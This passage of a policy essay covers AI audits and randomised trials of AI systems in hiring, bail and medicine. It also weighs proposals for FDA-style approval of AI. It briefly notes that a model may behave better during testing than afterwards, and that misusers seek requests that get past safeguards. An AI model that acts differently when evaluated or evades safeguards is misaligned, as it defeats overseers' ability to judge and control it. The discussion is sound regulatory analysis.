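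The first of these claims looked inconsistent with a record in which only nine of 386 ratios were low. It fits better with the later finding that just over half of published audits contain at least one low ratio, and the true share is higher if employers hold back their worst results. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact proportion, because sixteen people is a small group and auditors benefit when others believe that hiring tools need auditing.

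Two broader studies suggest that the difficulties are not unique to New York. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits or closely related work, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and possibly accreditation of auditors. Local Law 144, which the city had already passed, only partly adopts the first recommendation and does not address the last two.

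Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 435 auditing tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Many of the tools helped people set standards for a system or measure its performance, but far fewer helped them discover harms or get anyone to act on the results. New York's audits have the same imbalance, with many ratios and very little about what employers did afterwards.

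Firms that sell the audits have noticed some of these problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas, built to automate the New York audits. They ran into problems with the reliability of the data, the groups that the law leaves out and the impact ratio itself. The software can produce most of a legally sufficient audit, which also suggests that the law requires little judgement from an auditor.

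### Whether weak audits give false assurance

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company claim that someone independent has cleared its product. Goodman and Trehu called this "audit-washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. When New York's law took effect, for example, one headline announced that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

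These examples show that companies make excessive claims, but not that anyone believes them. Employers choosing between vendors are probably more likely to be misled than job seekers, since even trained students could barely find the audits. A personnel manager who sees that a tool has "passed an independent bias audit" has little reason to ask whether the scores came from real people. As far as I know, no one has tested whether such claims change what employers buy or make them check a tool less carefully.

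The usual defence of weak audits is that they are a first step that gives companies practice, creates a market for auditors and leaves a record that others can criticise. Local Law 144 has produced such a record. The 116 published audits are now a public dataset, and without the law nobody outside these companies would know that more than half of the audits contain a low ratio. If companies published audits only to reassure people, the numbers would presumably be better. But this defence depends on the law improving, and more than three years after it took effect, the definition that lets employers exempt themselves has not changed.

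The best evidence that a weak audit system can be repaired comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

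Pollution is easier to measure than discrimination, and Gujarat had a legal limit to enforce, while New York has none. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Even so, New York could easily copy the repeat measurements. Each year DCWP could pick ten audits at random, obtain the underlying data and have a second auditor recalculate the ratios. The request for data alone would expose an auditor who had used random numbers.

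## Randomised trials of AI systems

The researchers in Gujarat could measure how better auditing affected pollution because they chose at random which plants got the better audits. Researchers can test AI systems the same way, by choosing at random which people or tasks get the system and comparing them with those that do not.

### Predictions that bring about their own confirmation

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in Harvard Business Review (2021) that predictive algorithms should go through randomised trials, perhaps under an agency like the FDA. Her main reason is that a prediction can change what it predicts. If a rating agency forecasts that a country will have financial trouble, investors may leave and cause it. If many employers use an algorithm that rates someone as a poor prospect, that person may never find work, and their unemployment then looks like evidence that the algorithm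 was right.

Suppose the ranking tool gives low scores to 100 applicants with career breaks, of whom 60 would have done the job well. Employers who follow the tool hire none of them. An auditor who looked at their careers five years later might conclude that all 100 low scores had been correct.

Véliz proposes dividing applicants at random into two groups. The algorithm scores everyone, but its decisions apply only to the first group, and people assess the second. If applicants in the second group later succeed despite low scores from the algorithm, the algorithm is probably faulty.

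This would catch the error but not measure its size. Recruiters still choose whom to hire in the second group, and the low-scoring people they pick probably have strengths the score did not reflect. To find out how many of the 100 would have done well, the city would have to hire some of them at random. Comparing everyone hired with the tool to everyone hired without it is easier, as in the trial of 400 vacancies described earlier.

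Trials can't directly show whether an algorithm relies on causes or on mere correlations, though Véliz also hopes they would. A trial measures what happens when people use the tool, so a tool that relies on a meaningless correlation could still pass if the correlation held throughout the trial.

### Four phases for imaging software

David Larson and Curtis Langlotz, radiologists at Stanford, proposed a series of tests for software that reads medical images. Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020) describes four phases, which Larson compares to the phases of drug testing.

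| Phase | Where the testing happens | What it would show about software that reads mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | On a small set of test images | Whether the idea works at all |
| Capability | In a controlled setting that imitates real conditions | How well it finds tumours on images from various scanners and patients, compared with rival products |
| Effectiveness | In a real clinic | Whether it does as well there as in the controlled test |
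| Durability | In clinics, for as long as they use it | Whether it stays accurate as patients, scanners and the software change |

Larson and Langlotz want doctors, not manufacturers, to define the task before any of this starts. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, radiologists rated lung damage on scales of 0 to 4, 0 to 6 and 0 to 25. If each manufacturer had built a different scale into its product, nobody could have compared the products. In *Building better diagnostic standards for medical AI*, a later Brookings article with Daniel Rubin, they also propose checking the software at every site that installs it, because accuracy often changes from one hospital to another.

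The scheme uses the phases of drug testing but has no control group. Larson and his co-authors describe an effectiveness phase that compares the software's accuracy in the clinic with its accuracy in the laboratory. Software could pass all four phases without anyone learning whether it improves outcomes for patients.

Researchers who run randomised trials of AI systems often leave important details about the AI out of their reports. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trial reports. A group of 103 experts and other interested parties rated 29 candidate items, and a smaller group agreed on the final list at a meeting. Under the guidelines, researchers should describe the skills users need, the setting, and how the system's inputs and outputs are handled. They should also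 state which version they tested and analyse its errors. The guidelines make trials easier to judge and repeat, but they don't require anyone to run one.

### Four trials at a glance

| Trial | What researchers assigned at random | Size | Main endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Women | 105,934 women | Cancers that appear between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without; no worse, but not shown to be better |
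| Risk scores for judges, Wisconsin | Court cases | About 30 months of bail hearings | New offences, missed court dates, days in jail | No significant difference |
| AI tools for programmers | Programming tasks | 246 tasks, 16 developers | Time to finish | 19% longer with AI |
| Medical advice from GPT-4o, Kenya | Clinicians | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no significant difference |

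### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main endpoint, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that condition.

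The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless credits the software with the 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

There is better evidence for two other benefits. The number of readings by radiologists fell by 44%, which matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce. Screening also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant rise in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening catches, therefore rose from 74% to about 80%:

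sensitivity with AI = 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80%

This figure can make a screening programme look better than it is, because it would also rise if the extra cancers were ones that would never have made anyone ill. Most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel reasonably takes as a sign of real benefit, but only longer follow-up will show whether fewer women die. The trial also covered one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, as a radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out.

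### Risk scores for judges

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could show how risk scores affect judges' decisions, which ProPublica's audit of COMPAS could not. From 2017 to 2019, court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for people who had just been arrested. It uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new offence, and comes with a recommendation on bail. Staff gave the assessment to the court official deciding on bail only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Prosecutors could not manipulate the allocation, because only a clerk knew which number came next.

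*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed some decisions. Among people whose risk of a new offence scored 5 out of 6, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Across all risk levels, 28% of defendants whose cases came with the score went on to commit a new offence, compared with 27% of the rest. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

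Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail made little difference. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay a small bail. Because the bail decision had so little effect, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime by guiding it. An audit of the score's accuracy would not have revealed how little the decision mattered.

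Judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the accuracy of judges with and without the score. Suppose judges without the score release 75 of 100 defendants, and 20 of those reoffend. Judges with the score release 74, and 19 reoffend. Both groups started with about the same number of future offenders, so the score led judges to impose bail on one more future offender and on nobody else. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to interim data from Dane County and found no improvement in judges' accuracy. They also estimated that replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model, would have produced worse decisions.

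A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much the setting matters. The score's recommendations were usually stricter than the judges in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah judges imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score and 46.1% when they did. The figures in its tables, added up, show that judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 24% when they had one. About 16% of the first group and 17% of the second were arrested again within two years, a difference that chance could easily explain.

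So the same score made some Wisconsin decisions harsher and some Utah ones more lenient. Someone who cares mainly about crime would conclude that the score made no difference in either place, but someone who objects to jailing people who can't pay might count Utah as a modest success. As in the COMPAS dispute, the data can't show which outcome should count, so that needs to be agreed before the trial.

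### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR in which sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

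| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The last two rows are the most striking, because the developers had just done the work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. AI systems were doing well on programming benchmarks at the time, and in an earlier experiment programmers had written a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code, with strict rules about quality. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

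METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, according to METR (2026). Both confidence intervals included zero. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

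Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of ten tasks and doesn't help with the other five. If the developer submits only the five it doesn't help with, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection problem worse.

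METR then surveyed people about AI's effect on their work. In the May survey, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed (METR, 2026). Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other subgroup.

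### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that uses GPT-4o to check what clinicians enter in a patient's record and warn them about possible mistakes. Staff from Penda and OpenAI first studied it across 39,849 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025)). Reviewers identified these errors from patients' records.

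In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested how an almost identical tool affected patient outcomes. They randomised clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician can't forget the tool's advice when seeing the next patient. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the control group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the raw result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. The trial makes a large effect unlikely in either direction, but a small benefit remains quite possible.

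Other results looked much better for the tool. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records without seeing the patients gave the AI group higher marks for diagnosis, treatment plans and completeness. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, put those improvements in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The experts also checked 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored 23% of the warnings, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were unjustified.

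A study in Nigeria suggests one reason why records can improve when patients' health does not. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers examine patients, write a care plan and then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers found the comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

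Laboratory tests agreed more with the physicians. The model's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and did not significantly increase the number of cases detected. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at identifying advice that would bring their plans closer to the physician's. Giving a person the final decision therefore offers little protection unless that person can tell good advice from bad.

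### How many people a trial needs

The Kenyan trial was large, but treatment rarely failed, so there were few failures to compare. For an endpoint that either happens or doesn't, researchers can estimate the necessary size in advance:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

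Suppose 60% of the city's new staff turn out well now, and the city hopes that the ranking tool will raise this to 65%:

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470 per group

Now suppose that a harm affects 1 person in 1,000, and the city wants to know whether the tool doubles it:

7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 per group

The city fills only 400 vacancies a year, so even the first trial would take more than seven years. A one-year trial, with 200 vacancies per group, could reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points, from 60% to 73%. Several cities would have to run the trial together.

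| Difference to detect | Needed per group | Actual size per group |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | About 10,800 patients | About 4,700 |
| Sweden: interval cancers fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 | About 590,000 women | About 53,000 |

The Kenyan figure is too low because it does not account for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions.

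When nobody suffers the harm during a trial, the results can still be used to estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 independent uses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. Three thousand uses without a case are therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of uses gives the approximate upper limit at this 5% threshold, so it takes about three million uses without a case to rule out a rate above one in a million.

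### When the product changes first

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of its software, and hospitals can now get version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update may well be an improvement, but these figures give little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

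Drugs don't change in this way, so their regulators rarely have to decide how much of an old trial still applies. One answer is a retesting rule, which lists the changes that require a new test. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) show in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* that routine retesting is affordable. Their company's software turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical records. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing marking criteria for 823 cases, and testing each new version on those cases then cost about $3,600. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, mostly when the company switched to newer underlying models.

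A test on fixed cases measures only how a system performs on records, and the Kenyan trial showed how little a good score can reveal about patients. It would be sensible to accept such a test for small updates and require a new trial when the model or its purpose changes, though someone would have to decide which updates count as small.

### When one person's treatment affects another

The calculations so far assume that what happens to one person doesn't affect anyone else. In Kenya, clinicians with the tool worked alongside clinicians without it and could pass on what they learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access. Both would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. Judges may also apply what they learn from cases with a score to cases without one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025)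 uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes when researchers distribute the same cases among judges differently.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole clinics, courts or cities, but people at the same site resemble one another, so each adds less information. The required size grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of people at each site and *ρ* measures how alike they are. Take *ρ* to be 0.01, which is a modest assumption. With about 91 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, the 1,470 people per group in the first example would become about 2,800. With whole clinics of about 584 patients each, they would become about 10,000.

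Whole-site trials also fit the way organisations introduce software. A health service that can't install a tool everywhere at once could choose the order at random and compare the early sites with those still waiting. This helps with the difficulty METR ran into, because asking people to wait for a tool is easier than asking them to give it up. METR is considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It expects the last design to discourage even more people from joining.

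### General-purpose models and rare disasters

A drug company asks for approval of a drug to treat a particular disease. A general-purpose language model may help one person write a letter and another decide whether to see a doctor, so a trial of the model has no obvious endpoint. Agweyu and colleagues had this problem even within primary care, where no single disease captures what the tool is meant to do. Testing twenty uses of a model, each in a trial the size of the first example, would require 58,800 people. A regulator could instead require trials only for specific high-stakes uses, such as advising clinicians, and make the company that sells the model for that use responsible for them. Those trials would provide little evidence about the same model in other uses.

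Staged release can extend the search for uncommon harms. If a developer allows 3,000 uses, then 30,000, then 300,000, and sees no serious harm, it can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 after the first stage and above 1 in 100,000 after the last. This works only if someone would notice the harm and trace it to the model before the next stage. It also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, but a criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for a request that gets past the safeguards.

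Some harms are too serious for this approach. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, even one case would be a disaster, and no regulator could wait to count the cases in each group. Researchers can try to provoke such failures under controlled conditions, as in the tests of internal models described earlier. They may learn that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in the world.

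## Arguments for and against approving AI as drugs are approved

A software company can sell a hiring tool to a city without testing it on any vacancies, so it has little reason to pay for a trial that needs nearly 3,000. Supporters of approval regulation want a regulator to block the sale until the company produces the evidence. Most opponents accept that AI can cause harm but expect such a regulator to do more harm than it prevents.

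### Three proposals

The lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued for a new federal agency from three premises:

1. Companies can't reliably predict or explain how learning algorithms fail. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, and its engineers could only guess why.
2. Courts will struggle to assign blame afterwards. If the ranking tool rejected women unfairly, the cause might be a programmer's typo, the city's old decisions or chance, and the city and the company could blame each other.
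3. Some algorithms, such as those that drive cars or run power grids, could do grave harm before the courts or the market corrected them.

If all three premises are true, someone should check the most dangerous algorithms before they go on sale. The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A judge has let the claims against Workday go ahead, so courts can at least take up such cases, though slowly.

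According to the abstract of *An FDA for Algorithms*, the proposed agency could sort algorithms into categories, block the sale of an algorithm until trials had proved it safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. It might, for example, approve a self-driving system only for highways. Disclosure could range from letting a few outside experts look briefly at an algorithm years later to publishing everything immediately.

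Most algorithms would go unreviewed. Tutt's sample scale runs from type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to type 4, a system that can repeatedly improve itself. The ranking tool would be type 2, a "black box" that is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. But this scale measures complexity, which is a poor guide to harm. The risk score that Wisconsin judges used can affect whether someone goes to jail, yet it would be type 0 because it is a simple formula, while software that recommends films could easily be type 2.

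Tutt's sample performance standards show how approval would shift the burden of proof. For hiring software, he suggests requiring 95% confidence that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. If a tool selects 30% of both men and women in a test on 60 men and 40 women, the confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.84. The company can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, so the regulator would refuse approval. With 600 men and 400 women, the interval narrows to between 0.82 and 1.21, and the tool would pass. A small sample would therefore count against the company under approval regulation, whereas in a discrimination lawsuit it tends to help the company because chance could explain any gap.

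The standard for self-driving cars is much harder to meet. Tutt suggests requiring 95% confidence that the cars have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show that, a company would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident before selling its first car. This would take a thousand test cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, more than two and a half years.

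Algorithms that choose what people see online learn from every click. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), an opinion article in Wired, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argue that these algorithms also change people's tastes, making them more predictable and more extreme, and that individual users may not notice this harm. Ordinary software tests check that new code runs properly and doesn't slow the rest of the system. The three compare this to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients.

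One article proposes that a regulator first simulate an algorithm's effects on society, then let a small group use it, and only then allow general release. The simulation would look for indirect effects, such as growing resentment between groups. This is the weakest step, because a simulation can only show effects that its designers know how to model, and they would need data on real people to check it. The small trial could supply some of that data if researchers randomly chose who got the algorithm and measured how their opinions changed. But it couldn't show what happens when most of a country uses the same algorithm and people influence one another. The article also offers no evidence for its central claim that these algorithms have pushed society towards extremes.

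The third proposal, *Certified Safe* (2024), covers frontier models and borrows most of its design from the certification of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for permission first. It describes the model, estimates how capable it will become during training, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. While the company trains the model under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to meet each one.
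3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

When the proposal appeared, American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft regulators have had decades of crashes to learn from. *Certified Safe* names five main challenges, including writing a complete list of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each. Without solutions to both, a regulator could follow the whole procedure and still not know whether the model was safe.

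### What AI Now learned from the FDA

The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needs an FDA. Many concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency. Its 2024 findings are more useful than the slogan of an FDA for AI, but they are informed judgements from a workshop and further research, not measurements of what approval achieves.

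The first argument is that a regulator's power to keep products off the market produces knowledge about them. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also produces its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Doctors can then decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, which helps protect patients when the regulator has been too lenient. Applicants ranked by the city's tool have no equivalent protection, because no one with a professional duty to them decides whether it is used.

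AI Now contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures in an AI system. The company usually chooses the methods and measures, and the testers look for weaknesses without establishing whether the product works.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe another way a veto changes behaviour. Drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, so they will need the regulator's approval again and want to be on good terms with it. Frontier developers, which release new models often, would have much the same incentive, but a company with only one hiring tool would not. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, so the agency is not responsible for everything people now know about drugs.

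AI Now's second finding is that regulators should require proof of benefit as well as safety. A tool that ranked applicants at random would tend to have impact ratios close to 1 and so do well in a New York audit, but it would be useless. Without evidence of a benefit, a regulator can't judge whether any harm is worth accepting. AI Now thinks this requirement could threaten the existence of some kinds of AI product, because nobody has a good way to test whether they achieve what they are supposed to.

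It also matters who benefits. The ranking tool would save the city's recruiters time, but applicants would suffer from its mistakes. If a regulator measured only the hours recruiters saved, it could approve a tool that saved money by choosing worse people. AI Now therefore wants regulators to count benefits to the public as well as the buyer's profits.

Third, the FDA's approach fits specific applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. A regulator can ask whether a tool ranks applicants well, but no one can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might do. For those models, AI Now would at least require documentation, including of the training data, so that companies building on them can test their own products properly. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide.

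The institute also warns that the FDA becomes much weaker once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, and had submitted another eight for review. An AI regulator that approved products early because companies promised to provide evidence later could expect the same difficulty.

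### Testing the analogy

| Feature | A typical drug | The city's ranking tool | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | The molecule stays the same | Changes with each retraining | Developers, customers and connected software can all change how it behaves |
| Defined use | The label lists approved uses | Ranking applicants for the city's jobs | Almost anything a user can describe |
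| Measurable endpoint | Survival, blood pressure, known side effects | How well new staff do; impact ratio | None for the model as a whole |
| Controllable point of sale | Doctors and insurers stand between company and patient | A contract with the city | Online access, free downloads, use inside the company |
| Harm limited to the user | Mostly | No, applicants bear most of it | No, strangers can suffer from misuse |

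The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If every customer adjusts a model differently, a failure at one company may reveal little about the risk at another. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the law helps define what counts as a new drug. A law could likewise define an AI product as a particular version with particular settings, and add a retesting rule. This would work for the ranking tool but would be much harder for a model that thousands of companies can retrain.

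The uses of a drug are less predictable than the analogy with AI suggests. Tutt points out that Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered the drug's best-known use. But each new use of a drug still involves a disease and a group of patients that researchers can study, whereas a general-purpose model may acquire a new use whenever somebody types a request.

The risks of frontier AI may be harder to measure than those of drugs. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can injure people, and they have long experience of measuring harms such as liver damage and estimating how often they will occur. With frontier AI, regulators may be able to name a possible disaster without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be other disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008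 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

Supporters of approval can reply that drug regulators didn't start with good measures either, and that Congress raised its demands over several decades as scientific methods improved. That history is a good reason to start collecting evidence about AI now, but it doesn't help much with the worst risks, because a regulator can't learn gradually from a catastrophe.

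*A controllable point of sale.* Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the AI policy organisation Encode, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from what developers do with models internally. She says a barrier to release would not reduce those risks and would make outside experts wait longer for access to the model. The attack on Hugging Face supports her point about internal use, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible.

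*Certified Safe* addresses this objection by proposing that developers need permission before training, though it lists unauthorised internal use as a challenge. A regulator could look for unregistered projects by monitoring the large data centres that frontier training requires. Carpenter and Ezell think this might work while training remains expensive, but more efficient methods could let smaller organisations, which are harder to find, build dangerous models.

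A patient who takes a drug receives both the benefit and most of the risk, and can read the label and refuse. A job applicant can't refuse an employer's ranking tool without giving up the chance at the job. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger than it is for many drugs, because better labels would not protect the people at risk. Trials are also harder to design, because researchers have to follow people who never chose to use the product.

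The ranking tool fits the comparison with drugs fairly well. Its main problems are that it changes and that it affects people other than its buyer, and a regulator could deal with both. The general-purpose model fits badly on every row. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approving frontier models are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't regard either as permanent.

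### Medical software

The FDA already regulates some AI as medical devices, so there is a precedent for approving software. Carpenter and Ezell describe the main rules for devices as similar to those for drugs, in that products must be tested before sale and the FDA bases its decision on the results.

Critics say that the FDA's premarket approval process suits hardware better than software. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the FDA designed it for physical devices that stay the same, and that it conflicts with diagnostic algorithms that keep learning. *Regulating Black Box Medicine* (2017) raised a similar concern and proposed that developers disclose the information behind their algorithms, so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could evaluate the algorithms in use and supplement the FDA's review.

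Reports from hospitals would help a regulator keep up with software that changes every few months. But they can't replace trials that measure patients' health, because staff may like a tool that does little for patients, as the Nigerian study suggests.

Medicine is also the easiest place to apply the drug-approval model to AI. The software usually has a stated purpose, a trained professional uses it, and medical records show what happened to the patient. Success there would support extending approval to other narrow, high-stakes tools, but not to general-purpose models. The case for requiring approval of hiring software would be much weaker if approval worked badly even in medicine.

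### The cost of delay

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them.

A sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), argues that delays in approving drugs lead to deaths. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites unnamed experts for an estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

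The comparison of timescales is misleading because the 10 to 15 years start with the drug's discovery, and the FDA's final review takes up only a small part of them. Carpenter and Ezell likewise attribute most of the cost of approval to the experiments that come before the decision. An AI trial would last as long as it takes to measure its endpoint, which for the ranking tool is a little over a year. Many updates would come out in that time, so the retesting rule would again matter a great deal.

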